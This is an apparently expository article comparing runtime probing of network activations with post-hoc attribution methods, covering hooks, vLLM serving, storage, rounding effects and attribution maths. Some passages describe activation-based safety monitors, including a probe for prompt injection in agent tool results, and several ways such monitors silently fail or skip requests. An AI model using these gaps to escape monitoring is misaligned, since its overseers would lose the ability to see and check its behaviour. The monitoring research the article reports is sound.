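# Runtime probing of neural networks compared with post-hoc explanation

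## What happens inside a network in one run, and two meanings of post hoc

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Runtime probing and post-hoc explanation are two ways to understand that arithmetic. Runtime probing records the network's internal state while it processes an input and then interprets the recording, often with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the recorded numbers. Post-hoc explanation starts from an output the network has already given and computes an explanation of it. The best-known kind is the saliency map, which shades the pixels of an image by how much they influenced the label.

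In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradients (explained below) of a deep image classifier to draw saliency maps. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points. The two approaches overlap more than their names suggest, partly because researchers use "post hoc" in two senses, one of which also covers probing.

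### One run of an image classifier

One example is the network that Simonyan and colleagues examined, which they trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its top label was wrong for 39.7 per cent of the validation images. The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and processes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds up the products, and most layers then apply a simple nonlinear rule to the sums. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning that small filters slide across the image and apply the same weights everywhere. Fully connected layers follow, in which each output depends on every incoming number. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one for each category.

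Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every photograph. The activations, which are the numbers the layers compute on the way from an input to its output, differ from one photograph to the next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A file of saved weights contains no activations, so anyone who wants to study them has to run the network on an input. When Alain and Bengio tried to attach probes to the first few layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, they found that those layers had a few million activations.

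The nonlinear rule in these networks is usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without it, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum of pixels, and you could judge how much each pixel mattered from the size of its weight. The ReLU makes different parts of the network active for different images, so no single list of pixel weights holds for all of them.

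One can still compute a gradient, which is how fast the output would change if some number changed by a very small amount. A backward pass computes gradients one layer at a time, starting at the output and working towards the input. In a chain with a single unit, an input of 2 multiplied by a weight of 3 gives 6, the ReLU leaves it at 6, and a final weight of 0.5 makes the output 3. Going backwards, the output changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in the ReLU's result, and so by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for each unit of change in the input. If the input were −2, the ReLU would return zero, a small change to the input would not change the output, and the gradient would be zero. The backward pass therefore needs a record of the forward pass, because the gradients depend on which ReLUs were on.

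Training uses backward passes to compute the gradient with respect to each weight, which shows how to adjust it. Simonyan and colleagues kept the weights fixed and computed the gradient with respect to the input pixels instead.

### One run of a language model

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, whose internal state has a more regular layout. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a position in the sequence. At every position the model keeps a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, credits this picture of a shared channel to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage,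 Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

A layer makes two additions. If $h$ stands for the vectors as the layer receives them, then

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Attn is attention, which moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions in the text (in models that generate text, only that position and earlier ones) and adds in a weighted mixture of their information. MLP is a small network that multiplies, adds and applies a rule, working on each position separately. The token "bank" enters with the same embedding, its starting vector, whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. The vector at that position can reflect the difference only after attention has brought in information from the neighbouring words, so the layer and position a researcher records matter.

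By the last layer, the vector at a position equals its starting value plus everything the layers have added. The equations omit a normalising step that rescales the vector, as do those of Barez and colleagues. The layers' contributions are not fully independent, because what each layer adds depends nonlinearly on what earlier layers added. Some image classifiers, including ResNet-50, have the same additive form.

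Finally, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes. "During the run" can therefore mean during one pass or during the generation of the whole answer. For example, a probe may read the fiftieth pass after that pass has finished, while the model still has 150 tokens left to generate.

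### After training, or after the output

The phrase "post hoc" doesn't specify what the explanation comes after. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses it to mean after training, and contrasts post-hoc interpretation with transparency. A person can follow the workings of a transparent model, for instance because it is small enough to step through by hand. Post-hoc methods extract information from a trained model, however opaque it is. The concept bottleneck model is a present-day version of the transparent approach, in which designers force the computation through a layer of concepts they chose in advance.

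Probing is post hoc in this sense, and several surveys classify it that way. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) defines post-hoc methods as those that explain a model after it has been trained, and its chart lists probes for grammatical structure among them, with gradients and Shapley values. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes probing as a source of "global, post-hoc explanations", global because the result concerns the model's behaviour over many inputs. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites doubts about probing as part of its case against the post-hoc approach in general.

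Other writers use "post hoc" to mean after the output. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), post-hoc explanations of specific decisions concern how a model behaved and why, not how it functions. Someone whose loan application was rejected by a model wants this kind of explanation. Learning that a probe can recover applicants' ages from the fourth layer with 90 per cent accuracy would not help them.

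The two senses get mixed in practice. Madsen and colleagues define post hoc relative to training, yet they say such methods are useful in legal proceedings, where somebody may have to explain a past decision. They also warn that the terminology is not standardised. For example, they list attention weights as an intrinsic method, meaning one that relies on the model's own design, whereas *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) groups inspection of the same weights with attribution methods.

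Only the sense "after the output" is of much use for a comparison with runtime probing, because the wider sense, "after training", covers nearly every method on both sides. Post-hoc explanation here therefore means an account of an output, computed after the network has produced it. The wider sense also doesn't fit all probing, since Alain and Bengio measured the layers of a digit-recognising network both before and after training, and they proposed probes partly to monitor training.

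### Why timing does not divide the methods

Some post-hoc methods, like runtime methods, look inside the network. A saliency map is computed after the forward pass, but it requires full access to the network's interior because the backward pass goes through every layer and uses the record of which ReLUs were on. It is also fast to compute, since Simonyan and colleagues needed only a single backward pass for each map, and a program could draw the map before anyone saw the label. But the map shows little about the interior, because the calculation multiplies the internal detail together until one number per pixel remains. As Barez and colleagues point out, saliency maps can highlight influential regions of an image without revealing how the layers represent those pixels.

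Attribution methods score each part of the input for its share in, or influence on, the output. Some of them use only the network's inputs and outputs. Occlusion blanks out part of the input and measures the drop in performance. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input by considering every subset of them. With 20 parts there are about a million subsets, so practical versions approximate the values. These methods also require running the network, but on altered inputs that no user submitted.

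Probing studies do most of their work after the run. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* describes the usual order, in which researchers put a collection of sentences through a model, collect the internal vectors, and then train a classifier to predict a property such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. Only the copying of the vectors has to happen during the forward pass, typically through a hook, a function attached to a layer that the software calls as the layer runs. Once trained, the probe can score new activations as they appear, so it can also serve as a monitor.

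Some methods belong on both sides. Lipton describes explaining a diagnosis by example. After the network classifies a tumour as malignant, a program searches for earlier cases with the most similar hidden-layer activations and presents them as the reason. This method explains an output already given, and it uses recorded internal state to do so.

### Three questions

It is more useful to sort the methods by the question that each can answer.

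- **Attribution:** which parts of the input does the output depend on?
- **Decodability:** what can be read from the internal state?
- **Use:** which parts of that state does the output depend on?

Millière and Buckner divide the field along the same lines, into attribution, probing and causal intervention.

Attribution and probing can give different answers about the same prediction. Madsen and colleagues imagine a film-review classifier that wrongly gives the phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" a probability of only 0.18 of being negative. An attribution method would score the five words, and might show that "handsome" pushed the classifier towards a positive verdict. A probe on the internal vectors might detect a signal of disapproval at the position of "unfulfilling". That would suggest the classifier had represented the criticism, but it wouldn't show whether the later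 layers used that signal. To find out, an experimenter has to change the signal in a fresh run and check whether the probability changes. Ablation removes the activation, or one direction in it, while patching replaces it with its value from another run, perhaps on a review that the classifier got right.

A network may not use information that can be decoded from it, though it is easy to assume that it does. Millière and Buckner give the example of someone who throws block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, one might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would infer that the pond represents the word. On the interventionist account they adopt, something is a direct cause only if some change to it would change the effect while everything else stays fixed. In this sense, a network uses information when changing that information changes the output. Barez and colleagues apply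 a similar test to decide what belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internals produce its behaviour. Probing passes the test only if someone also intervenes on the direction the probe found.

Attribution and use are more similar than they seem, since both concern what the output depends on. Backpropagation can stop at any layer before the input, and the gradient then scores activations instead of pixels. This score is still only a prediction of the effect of a very small change, and it can be wrong, whereas patching makes a change, often a large one, and observes the result.

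The table places six methods. One of them, the verbalizer, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

| Method | What it reads or changes | When | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | The gradient of one output score, carried back through every layer to the input | After a forward pass, in one backward pass | Attribution |
| Shapley values | Outputs only, over many altered inputs | After the output, in new runs | Attribution |
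| Linear probe | Activations at a chosen layer and position | Copying during the run; training usually later; a trained probe can also score live runs | Decodability |
| Patching | Activations, which it replaces with values from another run | In a new run, once the values are on record | Use |
| Verbalizer | Activations, which it turns into sentences | Any time after the copying | Decodability |
| The model's own stated reasons | No instrument reads the state; the model generates more text | Before or after the answer | Offered as an answer to attribution or use, but a measurement of neither |

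A verbalizer's output and a model's stated reasons are easy to confuse because both are fluent sentences. A verbalizer takes recorded activations as input, whereas a model that gives reasons for its answer is producing more output, through the same kind of forward pass that produced the answer. Those passes have access to the model's internal state, so the reasons could in principle draw on it. Barez and colleagues call this possibility privileged access and list it among the field's unproven hypotheses. Under this hypothesis, a model interpreting itself may, with suitable prompting, reach internal variables that an observer of its behaviour could not reliably recover.

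An explanation's fluency is not evidence of whether it accurately describes a model's computation. Lipton discussed an early system similar to the verbalizer, in which one model chose actions in a game and a second translated the first one's internal state into explanations of strategy. Its developers trained the second model to reproduce what human players had said about their own play. Lipton noted that the explanations could sound right without being faithful to the computation that chose the action.

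## Recording the internal state of a running network

Every method that reads activations starts by copying them out of a run. On a research machine this takes about ten lines of code. Companies that serve a model to many users run it on software built for speed, and several of the techniques that make the software fast interfere with copying.

### Attaching a hook

The researcher first chooses a layer and one or more token positions. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because attention can bring information from the whole prompt to that position, and the model has not yet written any of its answer. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) surveyed 20 published methods that read or change a language model's internal state, and found that most work on the vector just after a layer's MLP. The number of layers varies more, from a hallucination probe that reads a single layer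 to methods that alter the model's behaviour by writing to every layer.

The next step is to attach a hook to the chosen layer. The documentation of PyTorch, the library that most researchers use to build and run networks, specifies that a hook receives the layer, its input and its output each time the layer has computed an output. In simplified form, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
records = []

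def save(module, input, output):
    vector = copy_to_cpu(output[0, position])
    records.append((prompt_id, layer, position, vector))

handle = model.layers[layer].register_forward_hook(save)

for prompt_id, text in prompts:
    tokens = tokenize(text)
    position = len(tokens) - 1      # last token of the prompt
    model(tokens)                   # one forward pass; save runs once

handle.remove()
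```

The function `save` copies one vector from the graphics processor (GPU), where the model runs, to the computer's main memory. Activations left on the GPU can soon fill its memory. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested a built-in option that moves the activations only after a whole batch has finished. It ran out of memory at a batch size of 64.

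The label saved with each vector records its prompt, layer and position, which are needed later to match the vector to the property a probe should predict. Mistakes here are hard to spot because a position that is off by one causes the probe to be trained on the wrong token without producing an error message. The last line detaches the hook, which would otherwise keep saving vectors during every later run.

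A hook can also fail to run. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on the library's developer forum, explains that hooks run only when a program calls the layer itself. Code that calls the layer's `forward` function directly bypasses them.

If the model writes an answer, the hook runs once per forward pass. The first pass processes the whole prompt. Each later pass usually processes only the newest token, because the model keeps the results that attention needs from earlier tokens. Each of these later passes therefore adds one vector per layer to the recording, and the researcher joins the vectors afterwards.

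The function above returns nothing, so the hook doesn't affect the run. If a hook returns a value, PyTorch uses it in place of the layer's output, which is how researchers patch and ablate activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in built around this difference. It gives access to the internal state of models running in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. In what the paper calls passive programming, the plug-in saves selected activations without changing the generated text, while in active programming it changes the activations and so can change the text.

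One of their passive examples is a probe for agents, models that use tools such as a web browser. Before the agent acts, the probe reads the last prompt token and estimates whether the next action will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's result. An active example adds a fixed vector to some layers to make the model better at following instructions. In both cases, a configuration file replaces the first step above. A sample file for an 8-billion-parameter model lists about 40 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) and specifies only the last token.

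### What production serving changes

In the pseudocode, `output[0, position]` selects a token from the only text the model is processing. A production server handles many requests at once. According to Blum and colleagues, it packs the requests' tokens into a single table with one row per token, and builds a new table for every forward pass. Row 37 might belong to one user's prompt on one pass and to another user's answer on the next. vLLM Hook's capture code therefore goes through the requests in each batch, checks which ones need recording, and extracts their rows. An error here would record one user's activations under another user's request.

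Some tokens may have no activations to record. If a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, such as a long set of standing instructions, the server can reuse stored results instead of processing that text again. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system for running monitors inside vLLM that avoids this problem by reading the prompt only at its last token, which vLLM always computes. A probe that averages activations over the whole prompt would have to leave out the skipped tokens.

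Compiled execution causes a more serious problem because it can bypass hooks written in Python. Normally, Python code launches each GPU operation. To save time, a server can capture the sequence of operations once as a CUDA graph, then replay it without running Python. The hooks don't run during a replay, but the model still produces normal text, so the output doesn't show that the recording is empty.

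PyTorch's compiler can cause a similar problem. Constable (2023) writes in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* that hooks attached before compilation should work, but that the compiled program does not check for later changes by default. A hook added after compilation may therefore never run, and a removed hook may keep running. Researchers can check for this by comparing the number of saved vectors with the number expected.

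One solution is to switch compilation off and accept a slower model. The other is to make the copying part of the graph. The system in *Language Model Security Modules* does this by replacing the chosen layer's forward function with one that first copies the relevant rows to a fixed place in GPU memory, so every replay of the graph repeats the copying. Version 1 of vLLM Hook also builds its capture into the graph by default, and uses Python hooks only when compilation is off.

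Large models are also harder to record because they don't fit on one GPU. Some servers put different layers on different GPUs, and others split each layer so that every GPU holds only part of a tensor (an array of numbers). When layers are split, a hook on one GPU may capture only a fraction of the vector. Yu and colleagues' system runs a separate recorder on each GPU and tags each piece with its place in the model, so that a program can reassemble the pieces later.

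Attention weights are harder to record than the residual stream because fast servers use FlashAttention, a method that computes attention in small blocks and discards each block's weights after using them. vLLM Hook saves the queries and keys, the vectors from which the model computes attention weights, and recalculates the weights for a few chosen heads. Blum and colleagues modified FlashAttention to output the weights above a chosen threshold.

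### Storage and delay

The size of a recording in bytes is tokens × layers × vector width × bytes per number. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, and servers commonly use 2 bytes for each number. Recording one layer takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or 8 KiB, per token.

| Tokens recorded | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 KiB | 256 KiB |
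| 10,000 | 78 MiB | 2.4 GiB |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6 GiB | 244 GiB |

The text takes only a few bytes per token. Activations take more space in larger models, which are wider and have more layers. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, calculate that the activations for 1,500 tokens take 1.97 GB in a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Saving the separate outputs of attention and the MLP as well would bring this to about 5.9 GB.

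Training a probe rarely requires a full recording. Storing one vector per prompt at one layer takes 78 MiB for 10,000 prompts, regardless of their length. A live monitor can store even less by computing its score on the GPU and then discarding the activations.

Copying a single layer's activations hardly slows the model down. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, timed the capture of one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. At batch size one, where a forward pass took about 26 milliseconds, the capture added no measurable delay. At batch size eight, it added 0.067 per cent. The captured activations took up between 4 and 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text. These measurements don't include running the probe. A linear probe on one vector needs only a few thousand multiplications, but some monitors are much larger.

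Recording many layers adds more overhead, and the amount depends heavily on how the activations are copied. Yu and colleagues placed seven hooks in every layer of three models, for a total of 252 in the smallest. Ordinary PyTorch hooks added 34 to 60 per cent overhead. Their own system, which first copies the activations to reserved GPU memory and then moves them to main memory in the background, added 0.4 to 6.8 per cent.

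Ko and colleagues also tested an earlier version of vLLM Hook, which made the model wait for every copy to finish and prevented the server from replaying its graphs. At just one request per second, the typical wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 without the plug-in. They say version 1, which does the capture inside the graph, slows generation only slightly.

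The connection between the GPU and main memory limits how fast any design can move data. When Yu and colleagues recorded 325 points in a model, including all its attention weights, the overhead rose to between 575 and 726 per cent. An operator who reaches this limit has to slow the service down or leave some requests unrecorded. A safety monitor that depends on the exported data cannot check the unrecorded requests.

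### Whether a second run gives the same activations

Saving only the text and running it through the model again when someone needs the activations avoids most of the storage. A single pass over the finished text gives the vectors at every position. In principle nothing is lost, because with fixed weights the activations depend only on the text. Gao describes this as a limit on all probes, since activations contain no information about an outcome beyond what is in the full input that produced them, although a probe may extract that information with far less computation than a classifier reading the text.

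Two runs on the same text can give slightly different activations, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. GPU software often changes the order of its additions with the batch size, so a request's activations can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

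Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect probes. He ran three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in fp32, which uses 4 bytes per number, and in fp16 and bf16, which use 2. bf16 covers a wider range of values than fp16 but rounds more coarsely. Khatri recorded activations from four layers at the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. He then trained 768 probes, each on activations from one setting, to classify film reviews by sentiment or to detect spam text messages, and tested them on activations from the other settings.

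The probes were very stable at the last prompt token, where both runs read identical text. In bf16, changing the batch size shifted the activations of the two larger models by about 1 per cent. But across 1,392 comparisons, no probe's accuracy changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076 per cent of individual verdicts changed. In fp32, changing the batch size alone did not alter any verdict, at the prompt or later.

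The results were different once the models began generating text. Khatri had them always choose the highest-scoring next token, so any difference between two runs came from rounding. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text. In bf16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1 per cent of cases, and by the 20th token a quarter of the runs differed. In services that choose tokens partly at random, that randomness also makes the texts differ.

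At the 20th generated token, 2.8 per cent of the probes' verdicts differed between runs. Almost all of these differences came from the comparisons in which the text had diverged, about 21 per cent of the total, where 12.9 per cent of verdicts changed. Where the tokens matched, only 0.15 per cent changed, and even that may be too high, since Khatri compared tokens at only four positions and could have missed differences in between. So the verdicts changed mostly because the text differed, and rounding had little direct effect on the probes.

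Most of these changes in verdict don't show up in average accuracy, which moved by only 0.31 percentage points at the 20th token because 6,671 verdicts switched in one direction and 6,813 in the other. An operator who looked only at accuracy would miss that a user's request might set off an alarm on one run but not on the next.

These results may make probes look more stable than they are in deployment. Sentiment and spam are fairly easy to classify, busy servers use batches much larger than 16, and a monitor that raises an alarm only on extreme scores may have many cases close to its threshold. A number format can also make recordings unusable. Some activations in Gemma-3-4B, one of the three models, exceeded 65,504, the largest number that fp16 can hold. The recordings from the middle layer onwards then contained no valid numbers, and Khatri had to leave out the combination of Gemma-3-4B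 and fp16.

It therefore makes sense to save the exact text, number format and batch size along with any activations. For post-hoc explanation, the saved answer should also be part of the input, because a researcher who gives the model only the prompt and lets it answer again may explain a different answer. Khatri similarly recommends that probes on generated text be applied after the text is finished, by running it through the model again in a fixed configuration. This makes the result for a given text repeatable but delays it, which matters if the monitor must stop an answer while the model is still writing it.

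### What access each method needs

To record activations, a researcher needs either the model's weights and the hardware to run them, or a provider that exposes activations. Most people use the leading commercial models through an interface that returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *eDIF*, note that the interfaces of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not expose activations or gradients. The companies themselves can still probe their models, as Google has done with Gemini.

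Anyone can download an open model, but running it may be too expensive. In tests by Heithoff and colleagues, a model with 70 billion parameters needed five GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. Researchers without such equipment can use a remote service such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, which keeps large models loaded on shared machines. A user writes code with the NNsight library to specify which activations to read or change, and the service runs that code on its own copy of the model.

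Heithoff and colleagues built a European version and tested it with 16 researchers in May and June 2025. The participants used it for several tasks, including patching and training probes. One of the main problems was how long the activations took to download. Running the probe on the server and downloading only its scores would avoid most of that transfer.

Gradient saliency, an attribution method, needs the model's weights or a service that computes gradients. Even a company with its own model usually has to rerun the input in different software, because programs built for fast serving don't keep the record of the forward pass needed to compute gradients.

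Occlusion, the sampling versions of Shapley values, and LIME work on a closed model because they need only inputs and outputs. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input. All three methods work best when the interface returns a probability for the answer in question. If it returns only text, the researcher has to send each altered input several times and count how often the answer changes.

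Probing requires access to a model's activations, and no equivalent method works from inputs and outputs alone. An outsider can feed a closed model's text into an open model and probe the open model's activations, but the results describe only the open model.

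## Attribution: which parts of the input the output depends on

Every attribution method assigns a score to each feature, or part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table. Different methods estimate different quantities, even though their scores look alike and can all be drawn as heat maps. Some scores are slopes, which estimate how fast the output would change if a feature changed. Others are meant as shares, which divide the output among the features.

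In the formulas below, $f$ is a network whose output is a single number, such as the score for one category, and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is the input. Some methods compare the input with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image. The running example is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6.

### Slopes

The gradient gives one slope per feature:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

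The gradient of the product $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3) is (3, 2). Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.01 raises the output from 6 to 6.03, an increase three times the change in $x_1$.

The slopes of 3 and 2 are not shares of the output of 6. A slope depends on the units. If $x_1$ is a length in metres, converting the data and the model to centimetres reduces its slope from 3 to 0.03 without changing the prediction. A feature can also have a steep slope and contribute nothing. In the model $5x_1 + x_2$ at (0, 4), the gradient is (5, 1), but the whole output of 4 comes from $x_2$.

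Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, group the common methods by what each one measures. They put plain gradients in their own group, as measures of sensitivity, and argue that gradients are unsuitable for finding what each feature contributed to a prediction.

### From slopes to shares

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

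$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

In a linear model with no constant term, the gradient times the input is exactly the feature's share of the output. In any other model, it is a prediction of how far the output would fall if the feature dropped to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. For the product of two features with values 2 and 3, it gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the first and 3 × 2 = 6 for the second.

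Occlusion makes the change and measures the result. It replaces one feature with its baseline value and leaves the others alone:

$$f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, x'_i, \dots, x_d)$$

With a baseline of zero, the product again gives (6, 6), since setting either number to zero makes the output zero. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing one feature. But the scores add up to 12, twice the output, so they cannot be shares of it.

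Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed integrated gradients to produce shares, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

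The path for the product starts at (0, 0) and runs through the points (2α, 3α). The slope with respect to $x_1$ equals $x_2$, so it rises steadily from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives $x_1$ a score of 3. For $x_2$, the slope averages 1 and the distance is 3, which also gives a score of 3. The two scores sum to 6.

Shapley values reach a division by adding whole features one at a time. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in the set $S$ have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. If $N$ is the set of all features, the score of feature $i$ is

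$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order, so the score is the average amount that $i$ adds over all possible orders. The product's two features can be ordered in two ways. If $x_1$ goes first, it adds nothing, because 2 × 0 = 0, and $x_2$ then adds 6. In the other order, $x_2$ adds nothing and $x_1$ adds 6. The scores are again (3, 3).

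Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ. For $x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients are (2/3, 1/3), because the function's slope in $x_1$ is twice its slope in $x_2$ along the path from the baseline. The Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2), because neither feature changes the output without the other.

LIME fits a weighted sum of the input's features to the model's outputs for altered copies of the input, and uses the coefficients as its scores. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit, so the scores estimate how much each feature matters on average within a neighbourhood that the user defines.

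| Method | What it estimates | Product, baseline (0, 0) | Product, baseline (1, 1) | Passes for $d$ features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope at the input | (3, 2), no baseline used | (3, 2) | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | Predicted drop if the feature goes to its baseline | (6, 6) | (3, 4), using input minus baseline | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | Measured drop if the feature alone goes to its baseline | (6, 6) | (3, 4) | $d$ + 1 forward |
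| Integrated gradients | Share of the change from the baseline, along a straight path | (3, 3) | (2, 3) | $K$ forward, $K$ backward, for $K$ steps |
| Shapley values, exact | Share of the change from the baseline, averaged over orders | (3, 3) | (2, 3) | $2^d$ forward |
| LIME | Local average effect | Depends on the sampling | Depends on the sampling | 1 forward per altered copy |

These methods need very different amounts of computation. For an image divided into 196 patches, occlusion takes 197 forward passes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives 20 to 300 as the usual number of steps for integrated gradients, and the number of patches does not affect it. Exact Shapley values would take $2^{196}$ passes, so programs usually estimate them by sampling random orders of the patches. Sampling 100 orders takes about 19,500 passes, and halving the typical sampling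 error takes four times as many orders. KernelSHAP, another common estimator, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but it weights the subsets of patches so that using every subset would yield the exact Shapley values.

### Choosing a baseline

Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the integrated gradients of the product from (3, 3) to (2, 3). The product is 1 at the new baseline, so the attributions sum to 5 instead of 6. Along the new path, $x_1$ changes by 1 and the product's slope with respect to $x_1$ averages 2, which gives an attribution of 2. The change in $x_2$ is 2 and the average slope is 1.5, which gives 3.

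Other baselines have a larger effect. With a baseline of (2, 0), $x_1$ doesn't change, so it scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 6. With (0, 3), the scores are (6, 0). Sarpong and Commey make the same point with this product at (1, 1), and they stress that none of the answers is an error. Each explains a different change, whether from nothing to 6, from 1 to 6, or from having one of the two numbers already in place. What the scores mean therefore depends partly on the baseline. An applicant refused a loan might want to be compared with the average applicant or with those who succeeded, and the two comparisons can give different reasons.

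For images, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image as the baseline, preferably one for which the network's output is near zero. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so every black pixel then scores zero, however much the network relies on it. A map explaining the label "black cat" could leave the darkest fur blank. Using the average image avoids this, but the average of the ImageNet photographs is a uniform grey, which doesn't look like a natural picture either. Some methods average the scores over many baselines drawn from real data.

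When a program computes Shapley values by filling in missing features from data, it can draw the missing values independently of the features that are present, or it can draw only values that usually occur alongside them. Suppose a model copies its first feature, so that $f = x_1$, and the two features are always equal in the data, with half the examples at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features. Drawing the values independently gives (0.5, 0), which correctly shows that the model ignores $x_2$, but it requires running the model on inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur in the data. Drawing values that occur together gives (0.25, 0.25), because knowing either feature is enough to predict the output, so $x_2$ gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

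According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend independent values for almost all uses, arguing that the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues, who had risk management in mind, object that independent values test a model on combinations that never occur in the data. The independent version is better for finding out what the network itself depends on, provided the network's behaviour on such combinations doesn't dominate the result.

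### Completeness

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete, which means that their scores sum to the change in output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. For Shapley values, this holds because the features' contributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ in any order, so their averages over all orders do too. For integrated gradients, the output's rate of change at each point on the path is a sum with one term per feature, which is the output's slope with respect to that feature times the rate at which the feature changes. Integrating this sum along the path gives the total change in output, and the integral of feature $i$'s term is its score.

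According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of 3 represents 3 units of output, but a slope of 3 does not.

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the computation that produced the output. Completeness is far too weak to guarantee this, because it fixes only the sum of the scores. For the product, the scores (3, 3), (6, 0) and (100, −94) are all complete because each pair sums to 6. A program that divided $f(x) - f(x')$ equally among all the pixels would be complete for every network, without examining how any of them worked. Even among path methods, completeness doesn't determine the scores, since any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives the same total, but different paths can divide it differently. If the path for the product raises $x_1$ to 2 before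 raising $x_2$, all 6 units go to $x_2$.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that a feature score zero if the function doesn't depend on it, which rules out the equal division. But integrated gradients give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, so they cannot show which internal computation produced the output.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete scores can also mislead about the function itself. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, the usual software name for Shapley values. Linear means roughly that the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of the scores for each function. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of models, including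 functions that can behave one way near the input and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide whether raising that feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Under these assumptions, no rule for turning scores into decisions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the worst case, the rule's rate of correct "raise" verdicts and its rate of correct "lower" verdicts add up to at most 1, and random guessing also achieves a total of 1.

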